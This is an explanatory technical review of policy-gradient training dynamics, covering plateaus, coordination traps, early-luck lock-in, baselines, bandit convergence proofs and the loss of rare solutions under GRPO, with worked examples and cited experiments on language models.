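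The main part of the task is a chain of numbered positions. At each position the learner can quit for a reward of about 0.5 or continue to the position below. Continuing all the way down earns nearly 1, so continuing is always the best choice. But the policy starts out choosing at random, so a learner that continues will probably choose wrongly further down and miss the larger reward. Quitting therefore earns more on average under this policy, and the exact gradient correctly makes continuing less likely.

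The probability of continuing keeps falling until the learner has mastered the position two places below, so the longer that takes, the lower it gets. A third action makes this worse. It gives a reward of about 0.5 and has a small chance of jumping to the neighbourhood of the position two places below. Once the learner has learned what to do there, this action is better than quitting, and it takes over before the probability of continuing can recover.

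If the position two places below took T updates to learn, the probability of continuing ends up around 1/T^1.5. In the two-action equation, an action with probability p needs about 1/p time units to recover. Roughly the same is true here, so this position takes about T^1.5 updates. Ignoring constants, if position 1 takes 1,000 updates, position 3 takes about 32,000, position 5 about 5.6 million and position 7 about 13 billion.

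The result holds for a learner that uses the exact gradient, begins with equal probabilities for at most three actions, and starts equally often from every position, so it doesn't depend on noise or an unlucky start. It does depend on a small, constant learning rate (below 0.00002 when γ is 0.99), an enormous number of positions, and rewards chosen so that quitting looks slightly better for as long as possible. Each position also has its own scores, so nothing learned at one position carries over to another, though it might in a neural network.

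The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee of fast learning, but it doesn't show that ordinary tasks behave like this one. The convergence theorem of Barzilai and colleagues, which gives much milder growth, doesn't cover such chains because it assumes that the right choice improves the odds of success throughout training.

### Changing the update

A *natural gradient* measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not its scores. In the two-action case this removes one of the two factors of p(1 − p), leaving

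dp/dt = p(1 − p)

The time for the right action's probability to rise from 0.001 to one half falls to 6.9 units. Making the right action ten times rarer at the start adds only 2.3 units to the wait instead of multiplying it. For tasks with separate scores at each position, including the chain, Li and colleagues cite a bound on the number of updates that grows with the square of the effective horizon and doesn't depend on the number of positions.

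Computing the exact natural gradient is impractical for a network with billions of weights, so common methods approximate it or borrow from it. Li and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why PPO, which descends from natural gradient methods, works well in practice. But Rad and colleagues calculate that PPO's limit on changes to each probability, which GRPO also uses, has no effect on the average motion when updates are small, so the limit alone doesn't shorten the plateau.

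A penalty for drifting from a reference model could, in principle, shorten the slow start. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses a version of GRPO that finds the exact best policy under such a penalty at each step. One step can then multiply the odds of success by a large factor, which is largest when success is rare. In practice, training takes small gradient steps towards that policy, and those steps are slow for the same reason as before.

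*Entropy regularisation* adds a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. Mei and colleagues prove that with this bonus the learner approaches its final policy exponentially fast instead of at the 1/t rate. However, this policy is not quite the best one. In the three-action example with a bonus of strength 0.1, the final policy takes the best action 73 per cent of the time and the second-best 27 per cent.

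Their remedy is to train with the bonus until the best action is the most likely one, then switch the bonus off. After t steps of the second stage, the expected reward is at most about 5K²/t below the best possible, where K is the number of actions, so a bad start no longer matters. The first stage can still be long, because the proof's limit on its length grows exponentially as the bonus weakens.

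The entropy bonus speeds up learning only slightly when a good action is already rare. In the two-action case, it multiplies the speed by 1 + τ · ln((1 − p)/p), where τ is the bonus's strength and p is the good action's probability. With τ at 0.1 and p at 0.001, learning is only 1.7 times as fast. The bonus helps more by keeping good actions from becoming rare. Li and colleagues leave open whether it would prevent the delays in their chain.

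### Starting from a higher success rate

Judging by the equations, it also helps to raise the success rate before using the final reward. Under Williams's rule, starting at a success rate of 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent cuts the wait by nine tenths.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs for a puzzle game about sorting robots, in a programming language invented for the experiment. The model had failed all 128 attempts at each problem, and GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test.

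Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded the model for the share of tests that each program passed. Progress levelled off after about 100 updates, with fewer than 0.01 per cent of programs passing every test. They then switched to the strict pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more updates, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a jump after a long plateau *grokking*.

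The curve resembles the one the equations predict, but sampling noise could produce a similar curve. Each update used 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, about 12 updates in 13 would contain no successes, so the model may have spent much of the plateau with no successes to learn from.

### Easier problems as stepping stones

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analyse a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, using exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. The network must apply a list of L instructions in order. It already knows how to carry out each instruction and has to learn only which one comes next. It is rewarded only when the final result is right.

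Let Δ be how much more likely the network is to take the right next step than an unrelated one. Once it has begun to favour the right instruction, its success rate is about Δ^L, apart from a small chance of guessing the result, and the gradient is proportional to

Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

For 20 instructions, the gradient is about 25,000 times smaller at Δ = 0.5 than at Δ = 0.9. The network starts out attending to all instructions equally, and for long lists its initial gradient is exponentially small in L. Supervised training escapes this flat region because it gives feedback on every step instead of only on their product.

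Mixing short and long lists also helps. The same weights select the next instruction in every list, so learning short lists raises Δ on long ones. But the gradient from short lists shrinks as the network masters them. If the next length is only a few times greater, the gradient from the longer lists becomes useful before the gradient from the short ones has faded, and progress continues. If the gap is much larger, the network has to rely on the small gradient that remains from the short lists, which produces a long plateau and then a jump.

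*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a similar contrast for a simplified transformer that follows links along a chain. The transformer learns in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) if it gets enough easy examples, but otherwise its behaviour is essentially unchanged even after exponential time.

Huang and colleagues then tested their prediction with GRPO on multiplication, using the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model passed 90 per cent accuracy within 100 updates when trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit numbers, but its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates when trained only on 5-digit numbers. When trained on a mixture of every length from 3 to 9 digits, it learned the lengths in order of difficulty. When the mixture contained only 3-, 6- and 9-digit numbers, progress stalled between lengths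 and accuracy on 9-digit numbers stayed at zero.

These runs used only 8 attempts per problem, so we can't tell from them whether the model stalled because the average update was tiny or because no attempt succeeded. The two mixtures can still be compared, since both used the same number of attempts. The model learned the longer multiplications only when the training set also contained slightly shorter ones.

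## When does being mostly wrong make the right step look bad?

In the previous section's chain task, the exact gradient lowered the probability of the right choice for a long time before that probability recovered. The gradient can also push a learner the wrong way permanently when a right step earns reward only if later steps are right too, and the policy usually gets those wrong. Extra attempts don't fix this, because they only give a more precise estimate of a gradient that favors the wrong step.

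### Two steps that have to match

Barzilai and colleagues give a small example. The prompt is a single digit, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The model then writes two more digits, one per step, each either 1 or 2. The verifier accepts 1, 1 after either prompt, accepts 2, 2 only after the prompt 1, and rejects every mixed answer. Writing 1 is therefore the right choice at both steps, because 1, 1 always succeeds and 2, 2 succeeds half the time.

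Suppose the model makes the right choice with probability p at each step. After a right first step, it succeeds with probability p, since the second step must also be right. After a wrong first step, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, since the second step must also be wrong and the prompt must be 1. The task-advantage ratio of the right step is therefore 2p/(1 − p), which is above one only when p is above 1/3.

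| Chance that each step is right | Success after a right first step | Success after a wrong first step | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 41.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% | 66% |

At p = 0.2, the average update to the right step's score under Williams's rule is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.4) = −0.032. The difference in parentheses favours the wrong step, and not by chance. By the formula for counting attempts, about 130 are enough to detect it. On average, each update lowers p, which widens the gap.

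Barzilai and colleagues prove that if both steps start with the same p and each update averages over unlimited attempts, the outcome depends on whether p starts above or below 1/3. If it starts below, the model ends up always writing 2 and succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If it starts above, the model ends up always writing 1 and succeeds every time. The result holds for any learning rate, and in their simulations with batches of 256, the outcome also changed at 1/3.

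The early success rate does not predict whether training will fail. A model that starts at p = 0.2 improves from 36 to 50 per cent, so its training curve rises and then levels off. A model that starts at p = 0.4 has a lower initial success rate, 34 per cent, but reaches 100 per cent.

### Weak signals and reversed ones

If two wrong steps together succeed with probability w, and mixed pairs never succeed, the right step looks better only when p is above w/(1 + w). This threshold is 1/3 when w is one half and about 9 per cent when w is 10 per cent.

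In the parity task described earlier, by contrast, the signal is weak but never reversed. For a model that guesses, a right decision about one of the d input bits multiplies the success rate by only 1 + 1/2^(d−1). But wrong decisions can't raise each other's success rate, because any wrong subset of bits succeeds exactly half the time. So the right decision keeps its advantage throughout training, and the advantage grows as the other decisions improve. With 20 bits, detecting this advantage would take more than four trillion attempts if the model guessed, but about 2,400 if it already made each decision correctly 90 per cent of the time.

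If each wrong step instead multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, every right step helps, even when the other steps are wrong. The table compares the three tasks for two steps, each of which the model gets right 20 per cent of the time.

| Task | Success after a right first step | Success after a wrong first step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each wrong step halves the chance of success | 60% | 30% | 2 |
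| Parity with two bits | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Matching digits | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

The first row seems to describe arithmetic reasonably well, since one mistake rarely makes a later mistake more useful. It fits less well when a model chooses between a sound method and a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is a guess that is right 10 per cent of the time, and the sound method needs five more correct steps. If the model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time, the method succeeds in 7.8 per cent of attempts, so training favours guessing. At 65 per cent per step, the method succeeds in 11.6 per cent of attempts, so training favours the method.

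### The climbing game

Researchers who train several learning programs (agents) to work together met this problem in the 1990s. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, by Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, proves that a single learner making several choices in one attempt receives the same updates as a team of agents who each make one choice and share the reward, if the learner has separate adjustable numbers for each choice. The two-step model meets this condition, so we can treat its steps as two players who can't see each other's moves.

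In game theory, a *strict Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which any player who changes alone does worse. Writing 2 twice is a strict Nash equilibrium because changing either digit alone cuts the success rate from 50 per cent to zero. Peshkin and colleagues also prove that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient learning. Their proof does not cover equilibria at the edge of the range of policies, such as this one, but it is easy to check directly that this one is a local optimum. If the steps are right with probabilities a and b, the success rate is ½ − (a + b)/2 + 3ab/2, which is below one half whenever a and b are both small but not both zero.

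Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, devised the *climbing game* to study how learners get to such equilibria. Player A chooses a row, player B chooses a column, and both receive the same payoff. The last column and row give each move's average payoff against a partner who plays at random. (The payoffs here follow the reprint in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020).)

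| | b0 | b1 | b2 | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | +3.7 |
| B's average | −6.3 | −5.7 | +1.7 | |

The highest payoff is 11, when A plays a0 and B plays b0. But against a random partner both moves lose heavily on average, and the safe moves a2 and b2 look best. Claus and Boutilier used Q-learning, in which each player keeps a running estimate of what its moves earn, increasingly favours the move that looks best and explores less over time. The players began with a2 and b2, for a payoff of 5. B then discovered that b1 earns 6 against a2, and after B switched, A discovered that a1 earns 7 against b1. They stayed there because any change by one player alone would lower the payoff. For a0 to earn more than a1, B would have to play b0 instead of b1 in over 47 per cent of games.

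Policy gradients fail in the same way. Shi and Liu (2022) found in *CURO* that both kinds of method can get stuck on tasks like this, a failure called *relative overgeneralisation*. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) proves a version of this result for two agents with softmax policies. Each agent's reward depends only on its own position and action, but their actions jointly affect where they go next. Every learner that starts close enough to the worse of two joint policies still converges to it.

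### Better credit assignment doesn't help

Claus and Boutilier also tested players that observed their partners' moves and recorded the payoff of every pair of moves. These players learned that a0 with b0 was worth 11, but they did little better because they still valued each move by what it would earn against the partner's current behavior. The coarse reward therefore explains little of the failure.

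Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for policy gradients in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A *centralised critic* is a value function that is given all the agents' observations and actions during training. Lyu and colleagues prove that when critics use the agents' full histories, a centralised one gives the same average update as separate ones. It therefore can't correct an average that favours the wrong move, though many researchers expected it to solve coordination problems.

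The same applies to restarting attempts partway through. In the matching-digits example, restarts would give success rates of 20 per cent after the right step and 40 per cent after the wrong one, with less noise than ordinary training. Both rates are correct for the current policy, so a process reward based on them would also favour the wrong step.

### What moves a learner across the threshold

The most direct remedy is to improve the other steps. In the matching-digits example, the signal for the first step depends only on how often the second step is right, and vice versa. If the first step is right 20 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, the first starts to improve while the second gets worse. The outcome depends on which one crosses 1/3 first. If the model follows the exact gradient in small updates, it reaches the right answer when the second step starts out right more than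 about 51 per cent of the time.

A trainer can also supply some of the steps. If the model is given a right first digit, it succeeds whenever it gets the second digit right, and only then. Once it has learned the second step, the right first step succeeds much more often than a wrong one. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) applies this idea to a chain of parity problems in which each output depends on the one before. The method reveals part of a worked solution, has the model complete the rest, and adjusts how much it reveals. The model learned the task this way from a limited number of examples.

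Changing the problems or the reward works by reducing the reward that wrong steps earn in combination. The answer 2, 2 succeeds only after prompt 1, so if that prompt made up 10 per cent of the training set instead of half, the threshold would fall from 33 to 9 per cent. A verifier that also rejected 2, 2 after prompt 1 would remove the threshold. Shi and Liu alter the reward to create easier versions of the target task, train agents on those first, and then transfer what the agents have learned to the target task. With this method, agents solved several tasks they had previously failed because of severe overgeneralisation.

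An entropy bonus can help too. Under Williams's rule, a bonus of strength τ changes the average update to

p(1 − p) · [(3p − 1)/2 + τ · ln((1 − p)/p)]

With τ at 0.1, the update at p = 0.2 still points the wrong way. With τ at 0.17, it is positive for every p up to about 0.997, so the model escapes from any start at which both steps are equally likely to be right. How large τ needs to be depends on the task.

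Another approach is to judge a move by the best payoff it could earn with a cooperative partner. Claus and Boutilier tried this on a second game, with two good outcomes worth 10 each, a safe one worth 2, and a penalty of 10 if the players aimed for different good outcomes. Using the best payoff alone did badly, because the players couldn't settle on the same good outcome. Weighting each move's best payoff by the chance that the partner would match it led to a good outcome every time.

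*Lenient* learners use a simpler method, ignoring low rewards that a partner's mistakes may have caused. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that when rewards are noisy, a lenient learner also ignores low rewards that correctly reflect a bad move. In the matching-digits example, the wrong pair earns the full reward half the time, so a learner that remembered only its best results would rate both digits equally and couldn't learn which is better. Most training on checked answers can also give bad reasoning full reward, since a lucky answer and a sound one both score 1.

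Learners can also take into account how their own moves will change what their partners learn. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) tests this on the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by cooperating, but one who tries to cooperate alone does badly. Ordinary policy gradients reached cooperation from 27.0 per cent of a grid of 441 starting policies, and the opponent-aware method from 42.6 per cent, which is still less than half.

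### How much of this carries over to language models?

The model in the proof trains only on successful attempts, but with large batches this restriction changes the speed of learning and not its direction. The proof also omits the usual penalty for drifting from the base model. Adding one would keep a poor model near its starting point, so it wouldn't help the model cross the threshold.

The assumption of fixed skills matters more, because a real language model may get better at later steps by practising them on other problems, and could then cross the threshold.

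The most important assumption in the example is that the model makes its second choice without regard to the digit it has just written. If that choice could depend on the first digit, the model would learn that 1 should follow 1 and 2 should follow 2. A right first step would then lead to success nearly every time, and a wrong one only half the time. If the model started from 20 per cent everywhere and followed the exact gradient, its probability of a right first step would fall to about 11 per cent and then recover.

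Peshkin and colleagues observed a recovery of this kind. In one of their games, the first agent chose between a safe payoff of 5 and a risky branch where both agents then had to pick the same action, earning 10 if they matched and losing 10 if they didn't. The risky branch is worth taking only if they match more than 75 per cent of the time. In a sample run, the agents first drifted towards the safe payoff. But the first agent still took the risky branch on rare occasions, and the agents could still gain by coordinating when it did. All ten runs ended with a payoff close to 10.

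A learner with access to its earlier steps may therefore be delayed rather than permanently trapped, though the delay can be long enough to make no practical difference. Language models fall somewhere between this learner and one without that access. They have access to their earlier steps, but they also share weights between positions, so a behavior rewarded in one place can spread to others.

### Has anyone measured the ratio?

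Measuring the ratio in realistic language models is still an open problem, but several papers come close. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) defines the equivalent quantity for a single token as the change in the probability of eventual success, and proves that a token has a positive advantage exactly when that change is positive. It doesn't measure the ratio, but it argues that deriving an answer should produce a series of such gains, whereas trying candidates one by one should produce much weaker ones.

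*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) estimates success rates by restarting Qwen3-4B from points within its own solutions. One of its collections covers 5,380 solutions, with 4 restarts from each point in the first pass and 8 in the second. With 8 restarts, an estimate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 18 points, so only large changes would be detectable. The success rates before and after a step would be enough to calculate the ratio if the step's probability were also known.

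*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) measures how much each step immediately raises the likelihood the model assigns to the correct answer. This method needs no restarts, but it could undervalue the steps at issue here, whose benefit appears only after several more steps.

The most informative figures may come from the intervention-training experiment described earlier. The model almost always failed, but it solved nearly three times as many problems after a corrected step as after its own error, so the ratio was well above one on those problems as a whole. However, the corrections came from a model that had seen a reference solution, and they may have revealed more than one step. A test for the trap would have to identify right steps independently of the outcome and look for individual problems where taking them lowers the success rate.

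## Can early habits or early luck fix the learner on the wrong behaviour?

In the matching-digits task, the average update favoured the wrong behaviour. A learner can also settle on the wrong behaviour when the average update favours the right one, because it learns only from the actions it takes. An action that succeeds by luck early on becomes more likely, so the learner tries the alternatives less often. If one of those alternatives is better, the learner now gathers the evidence for it more slowly.

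### One lucky success

Suppose a policy initially chooses equally often between action A, which succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and action B, which succeeds 40 per cent. One score controls the probability of A, and the learner follows Williams's rule without a baseline, so failures leave the score unchanged. In 40 per cent of runs, the first success comes from B and lowers A's score by the learning rate times A's probability.

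With a learning rate of 0.1, that success reduces A's probability from 50 to 48.8 per cent. The average update then raises A's score by about 0.005 per attempt, so it takes about ten attempts to reverse the drop.

With a learning rate of 10, the same success reduces A's probability to 0.67 per cent, or one in 149. Nearly every later attempt takes B, and each time B succeeds, A loses a little more. After t further attempts, A's probability is about 1/(149 + 4t), and the chance that A has still not earned a single reward is about

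(1 + 4t/149)^(−0.15)

| Further attempts | Chance that A has earned no reward |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 22% |

This chance shrinks to zero, so the learner is certain to get another rewarded try at A eventually. But the chance takes about 800 trillion attempts to fall to 1 per cent. About 9 per cent of all runs, including those in which A succeeded first, are still stuck on B after a million attempts.

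### Baselines with equal noise and different end points

A baseline doesn't change the average update, so researchers usually choose one for how much noise it removes. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that two baselines that leave the same amount of noise can lead the learner to different behaviour.

Most of their experiments used the natural gradient, the method that shortened the slow start in the exact-gradient equations. When the learner works from samples, it changes the score of the action it took by

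α(r − b) / π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. In one test, three actions earned fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy strongly favoured the worst one. Chung and colleagues calculated the baseline that minimises the variance of the update, then tried baselines half a point above and half a point below it. Those two have equal variance. They ran each version 15 times. With the higher baseline, every run ended on the best action. With the lower one, some runs ended on the action worth 0.7, and so did some runs with the minimum-variance baseline itself.

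The difference comes from the sign of r − b, the reward minus the baseline. If the baseline is low, r − b is positive for most actions, so taking an action makes the learner more likely to repeat it, even if it was a poor choice. Chung and colleagues call this *committal* behaviour. If the baseline is high, taking a mediocre action makes the learner less likely to repeat it, so it goes back to the alternatives.

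A simpler test had two actions with fixed rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1. Subtracting the baseline gives +2 for the good action and +1 for the bad one, so choosing either makes it more likely to be chosen again. Out of 100 runs at each of three increasing learning rates, 5, 14 and 22 ended on the bad action. Any baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this by making the difference positive for the good action and negative for the bad one.

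Finding a safe baseline is harder when there are more actions. Chung and colleagues prove that in one three-action problem the minimum-variance baseline can lead to the wrong action, while a noisier baseline reaches the best action with probability one. They also tested the policy's average reward as a baseline, and all 15 runs reached the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that the natural gradient with this baseline converges to the best policy when the learner works from samples. The variance is unbounded with or without the baseline, so in the proof the baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive rather than less noisy. This is mildly reassuring about GRPO, whose baseline estimates the same average.

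### How fast can a learner safely commit?

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) use the idea of committal behaviour to derive a general limit on learning speed. They examine how quickly the combined probability of all other actions shrinks if the learner keeps drawing the same action by chance.

Suppose that combined probability is 1/2 at the first draw, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. The chance that the learner has tried nothing else after n draws is

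(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/4) … = 1/(n + 1)

which goes to zero, so the learner will eventually try something else. Now suppose the combined probability halves each time, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. The product then levels off at about 0.29. The learner has a 29 per cent chance of never trying another action, even if it runs forever.

The plain softmax policy gradient is safe from being permanently fixed on a wrong action by early luck. Its update to the action it took contains the factor 1 − π(a), which shrinks as that action becomes more likely, so the other actions' combined probability can't fall faster than in proportion to 1/t. Natural gradients lack this factor, and Mei and colleagues prove that, without a baseline, the sampled natural gradient can settle on any action, good or bad, with positive probability. The same is true of a method that rescales every gradient to the same length.

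These methods learn exponentially fast when the gradient is exact. Mei and colleagues prove that a learner with no outside information about which action is best either reaches the best policy with probability one, but no faster than 1/t, or learns faster but sometimes fails to reach it. Averaging each update over a small fixed number of attempts doesn't change the result. The analysis assumes that each action always earns the same reward, so the only luck is in which action the learner draws.

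Two methods get around the limit. Mei and colleagues propose training an ensemble of learners. If each run has a 22 per cent chance of failing independently of the others, five runs will all fail about once in 2,000 tries, although the trainer still has to identify a successful run. Chung and colleagues prove convergence for a learner that gives every action a sufficient probability at each step, however unlikely that action is under its current policy. This is easy with three actions but impractical when the actions are all the possible answers to a mathematics problem.

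### Convergence at any learning rate

Real rewards are usually noisy, as in the 60 and 40 per cent example. Researchers study this setting as the *multi-armed bandit*, a single decision with several actions (arms) whose rewards vary from one try to the next. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gave the first proof that the plain softmax policy gradient converges to the best action with a constant learning rate. The method needs no special treatment for noise, because the noise in its updates shrinks as the policy settles.

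That proof required a very small learning rate. *Small steps no more* (2025) proved that the learner reaches the best action with probability one at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward.

1. The learner never ends up taking only one action. If it did, the other actions' scores would stop moving at some finite value, and the shrinking factor 1 − π(a) would keep the favoured action's score finite too. But finite scores give every action a probability that stays above some positive level, so the learner would keep drawing the others after all.
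2. The learner never drops the best action for good. If it did, it would still be taking at least two worse ones. The worst of those earns less than the policy's average, so its score can't keep rising, while the score of the best action has stopped at a finite value. The best action would then remain likely enough, relative to the worst of the others, for the learner to draw it again.

The paper also tests the theorem on four actions whose average rewards are 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, with ten runs of a million updates at each of four learning rates. All the runs at rates of 1 and 10 converged quickly. At a rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best reward at the end, and at 1,000, three were. But the runs at these larger rates that did find the best action settled on it far more completely than those at smaller rates.

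The stuck runs are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees convergence only in the limit. They resemble the worked example, where recovery was certain but could take longer than any real run.

The theorem also covers only a single decision, with a separate score for each action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends it to scores that are linear functions of shared weights, under conditions on how the actions are described. No such guarantee can hold for every task with several steps, because the matching-digits task has a wrong answer that no small change improves.

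### How small should the learning rate be?

For a finite run, the useful measure is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. Regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts if the learner settles on the best action, but in proportion to the number of attempts if it gets stuck on a worse one.

With two actions, the limit on the learning rate is mild. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) credits Baudry and colleagues with showing that the rate should be at most Δ, the gap between the two actions' average rewards, and that regret can stop being logarithmic at higher rates.

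With more actions, the safe learning rate can be as low as Δ². In Lattimore's example, two actions are nearly tied for best and many others are much worse. As the learner moves away from the bad actions, both good ones gain probability, but whichever is slightly ahead gains faster, which increases its lead. Unless the learning rate is tiny, the learner in effect picks one of the two at random before it has enough evidence to tell them apart, and by the time it has stopped choosing the bad actions, it has almost stopped choosing the other good one too.

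Lattimore's simulations used a gap of 0.002. If rewards have a variance of 1, detecting that gap takes about 2 million tries of each action, according to the formula for counting attempts. The learner commits much sooner. A learning rate proportional to the square of the gap, Δ², would be on the order of 0.000004. The effect seems to need more than a few actions, since it did not appear in a version with three.

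Lattimore proves that a learning rate below Δ²/(8 ln(2n²)) keeps regret logarithmic over n attempts. For a gap Δ of 0.1 and a million attempts, this limit is about 0.00004. The proof uses a continuous approximation of learning, but Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, obtains a similar bound for ordinary step-by-step updates and calls the required rate "disappointing".

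*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves that, when rewards have a variance of 1, regret is logarithmic for learning rates up to 2Δ/d, where d is the number of actions. For ten actions and a gap Δ of 0.1, that limit is 0.02. This appears to be a much better result, but the bound also includes a constant that grows exponentially with the number of actions. If all the worse actions are equally bad and the learning rate is half the maximum, the constant contains a factor of more than 3^(d−1), which is about 20,000 for ten actions and 2 × 10²³ for fifty. The result is therefore consistent with Lattimore's example, which has enough actions for the constant to exceed the length of the run.

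The loss in Lattimore's example is small because the learner ends up with an action only 0.002 worse than the best. Early luck is most likely to affect which action the learner settles on when the actions have nearly equal value, so a wrong choice loses little reward. Early luck can still make the learner's behaviour less varied.

### When equally good methods compete

Many problems have several correct solutions, and a verifier that checks the final answer rewards them all equally. Rad and colleagues prove that in their model of GRPO, whichever correct solution was most common at the start eventually replaces the others completely. This doesn't depend on luck, because the model follows the average update exactly.

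The more common of two equally good solutions gains faster, because a softmax policy raises an action's score in proportion to how often it takes that action. Suppose a policy starts by choosing correct method A 6 per cent of the time, correct method B 4 per cent of the time and a single wrong answer 90 per cent of the time. Solving the equations gives the following results.

| Success rate | Probability of method A | Probability of method B | A's share of successes |
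|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 60% |
| 50% | 35% | 15% | 69% |
| 90% | 73% | 17% | 82% |
| 99% | 91% | 7.5% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 2.7% | 97% |

The probability of method B rises at first because it is better than the wrong answer. It then falls, even though every attempt that uses method B earns the full reward. Williams's rule and GRPO produce the same table because they follow the same path at different speeds. An exact natural gradient would instead preserve the original 60 to 40 split between the two methods, since equal rewards would raise their scores equally.

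The last stages are slow, as they were with one right action and one wrong one. The model also gives each solution its own score. In a language model, two methods may share most of their steps, and training on one may help the other. (Whether the surviving method is soundly reasoned is a separate question.)

### Losing rare solutions

Sampling makes the loss of variety worse, because a group of attempts can leave out a rare solution altogether. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens. Let μ be the success rate and τ the probability of a particular rare kind of correct solution. The probability that a group of N attempts contains both successes and failures, and so produces an update, but does not contain the rare solution is

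(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

If 50 per cent of attempts succeed and 2 per cent find a rare solution, the probability that a group of attempts produces an update but misses the rare solution is 48 per cent for groups of 2, 84 per cent for groups of 8, 52 per cent for groups of 32 and 8 per cent for groups of 128. Small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare solution. Medium-sized groups produce many updates that reinforce only the common solutions. Since probabilities must sum to one, the rare solution can become less likely even while the total probability of success rises.

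In a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, the success rate rose at every group size, but with medium-sized groups most of the correct answers became less likely.

Plyusov and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using different group sizes. They measured the success rate of a single try (*pass@1*) and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 tries (*pass@256*). *Pass@256* stays high only if the model still produces its rarer solutions. Both measures are averaged over six sets of mathematics problems and given in per cent.

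| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| Groups of 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| Groups of 4 | 36.4 | 71.1 |
| Groups of 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| Groups of 16 | 38.4 | 67.5 |
| Groups of 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |

With groups of 8, the model became more than three times as accurate on a single try, but it solved fewer problems in 256 tries than before training. With groups of 2, its single-try accuracy was only about one point lower than with groups of 8, and its score over 256 tries was 11 points higher. A more direct test measured how training changed the likelihood of correct solutions that the base model had been unlikely to write. Training with groups of 8 reduced that likelihood more than training with any other group size.

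The dip in the middle fits the formula, though Plyusov and colleagues don't claim that the formula predicts where it falls. The loss of alternative solutions also can't be the whole explanation, because pass@256 fell during training even in a maze task where they counted only one route as correct. Across group sizes, GRPO's final pass@1 ranged from 65.6 to 75.8 per cent and its pass@256 from 67.3 to 76.9 per cent. The extra 255 tries added almost nothing, so the model was giving nearly the same answer each time, whether right or wrong.

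The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies a group's advantages by (1 − success rate)^γ, usually with γ at 0.5. A group with 7 correct answers out of 8 counts for about a third as much as before, while a group with 1 correct answer keeps 94 per cent of its weight. With groups of 8, this raised pass@256 from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent and pass@1 from 37.3 to 38.6. The method improved average pass@256 in all nine combinations of model and algorithm tested on mathematics, by a mean of 3.9 points. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, though, it only brought pass@256 back to about the 70.5 per cent the model reached before any training.

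### Overtraining on early experience

Early results change what the learner tries next, and they can also damage a neural network's ability to learn from later data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin et al., 2022) describes this damage in learners that store their experience and train on it repeatedly, which GRPO normally doesn't do.

In the most extreme test by Nikishin and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot took 100 steps, and its network then trained on those steps 100,000 times before normal training resumed. The robot failed to learn to run even after hundreds of thousands of new steps. The new data wasn't the cause, since in another test a fresh network learned well from the experience that a failing learner had collected. They therefore reset some or all of the network's layers at intervals and kept the stored experience. Performance dropped after each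 reset but recovered quickly, and it ended up higher than without resets on both Atari games and simulated robots.

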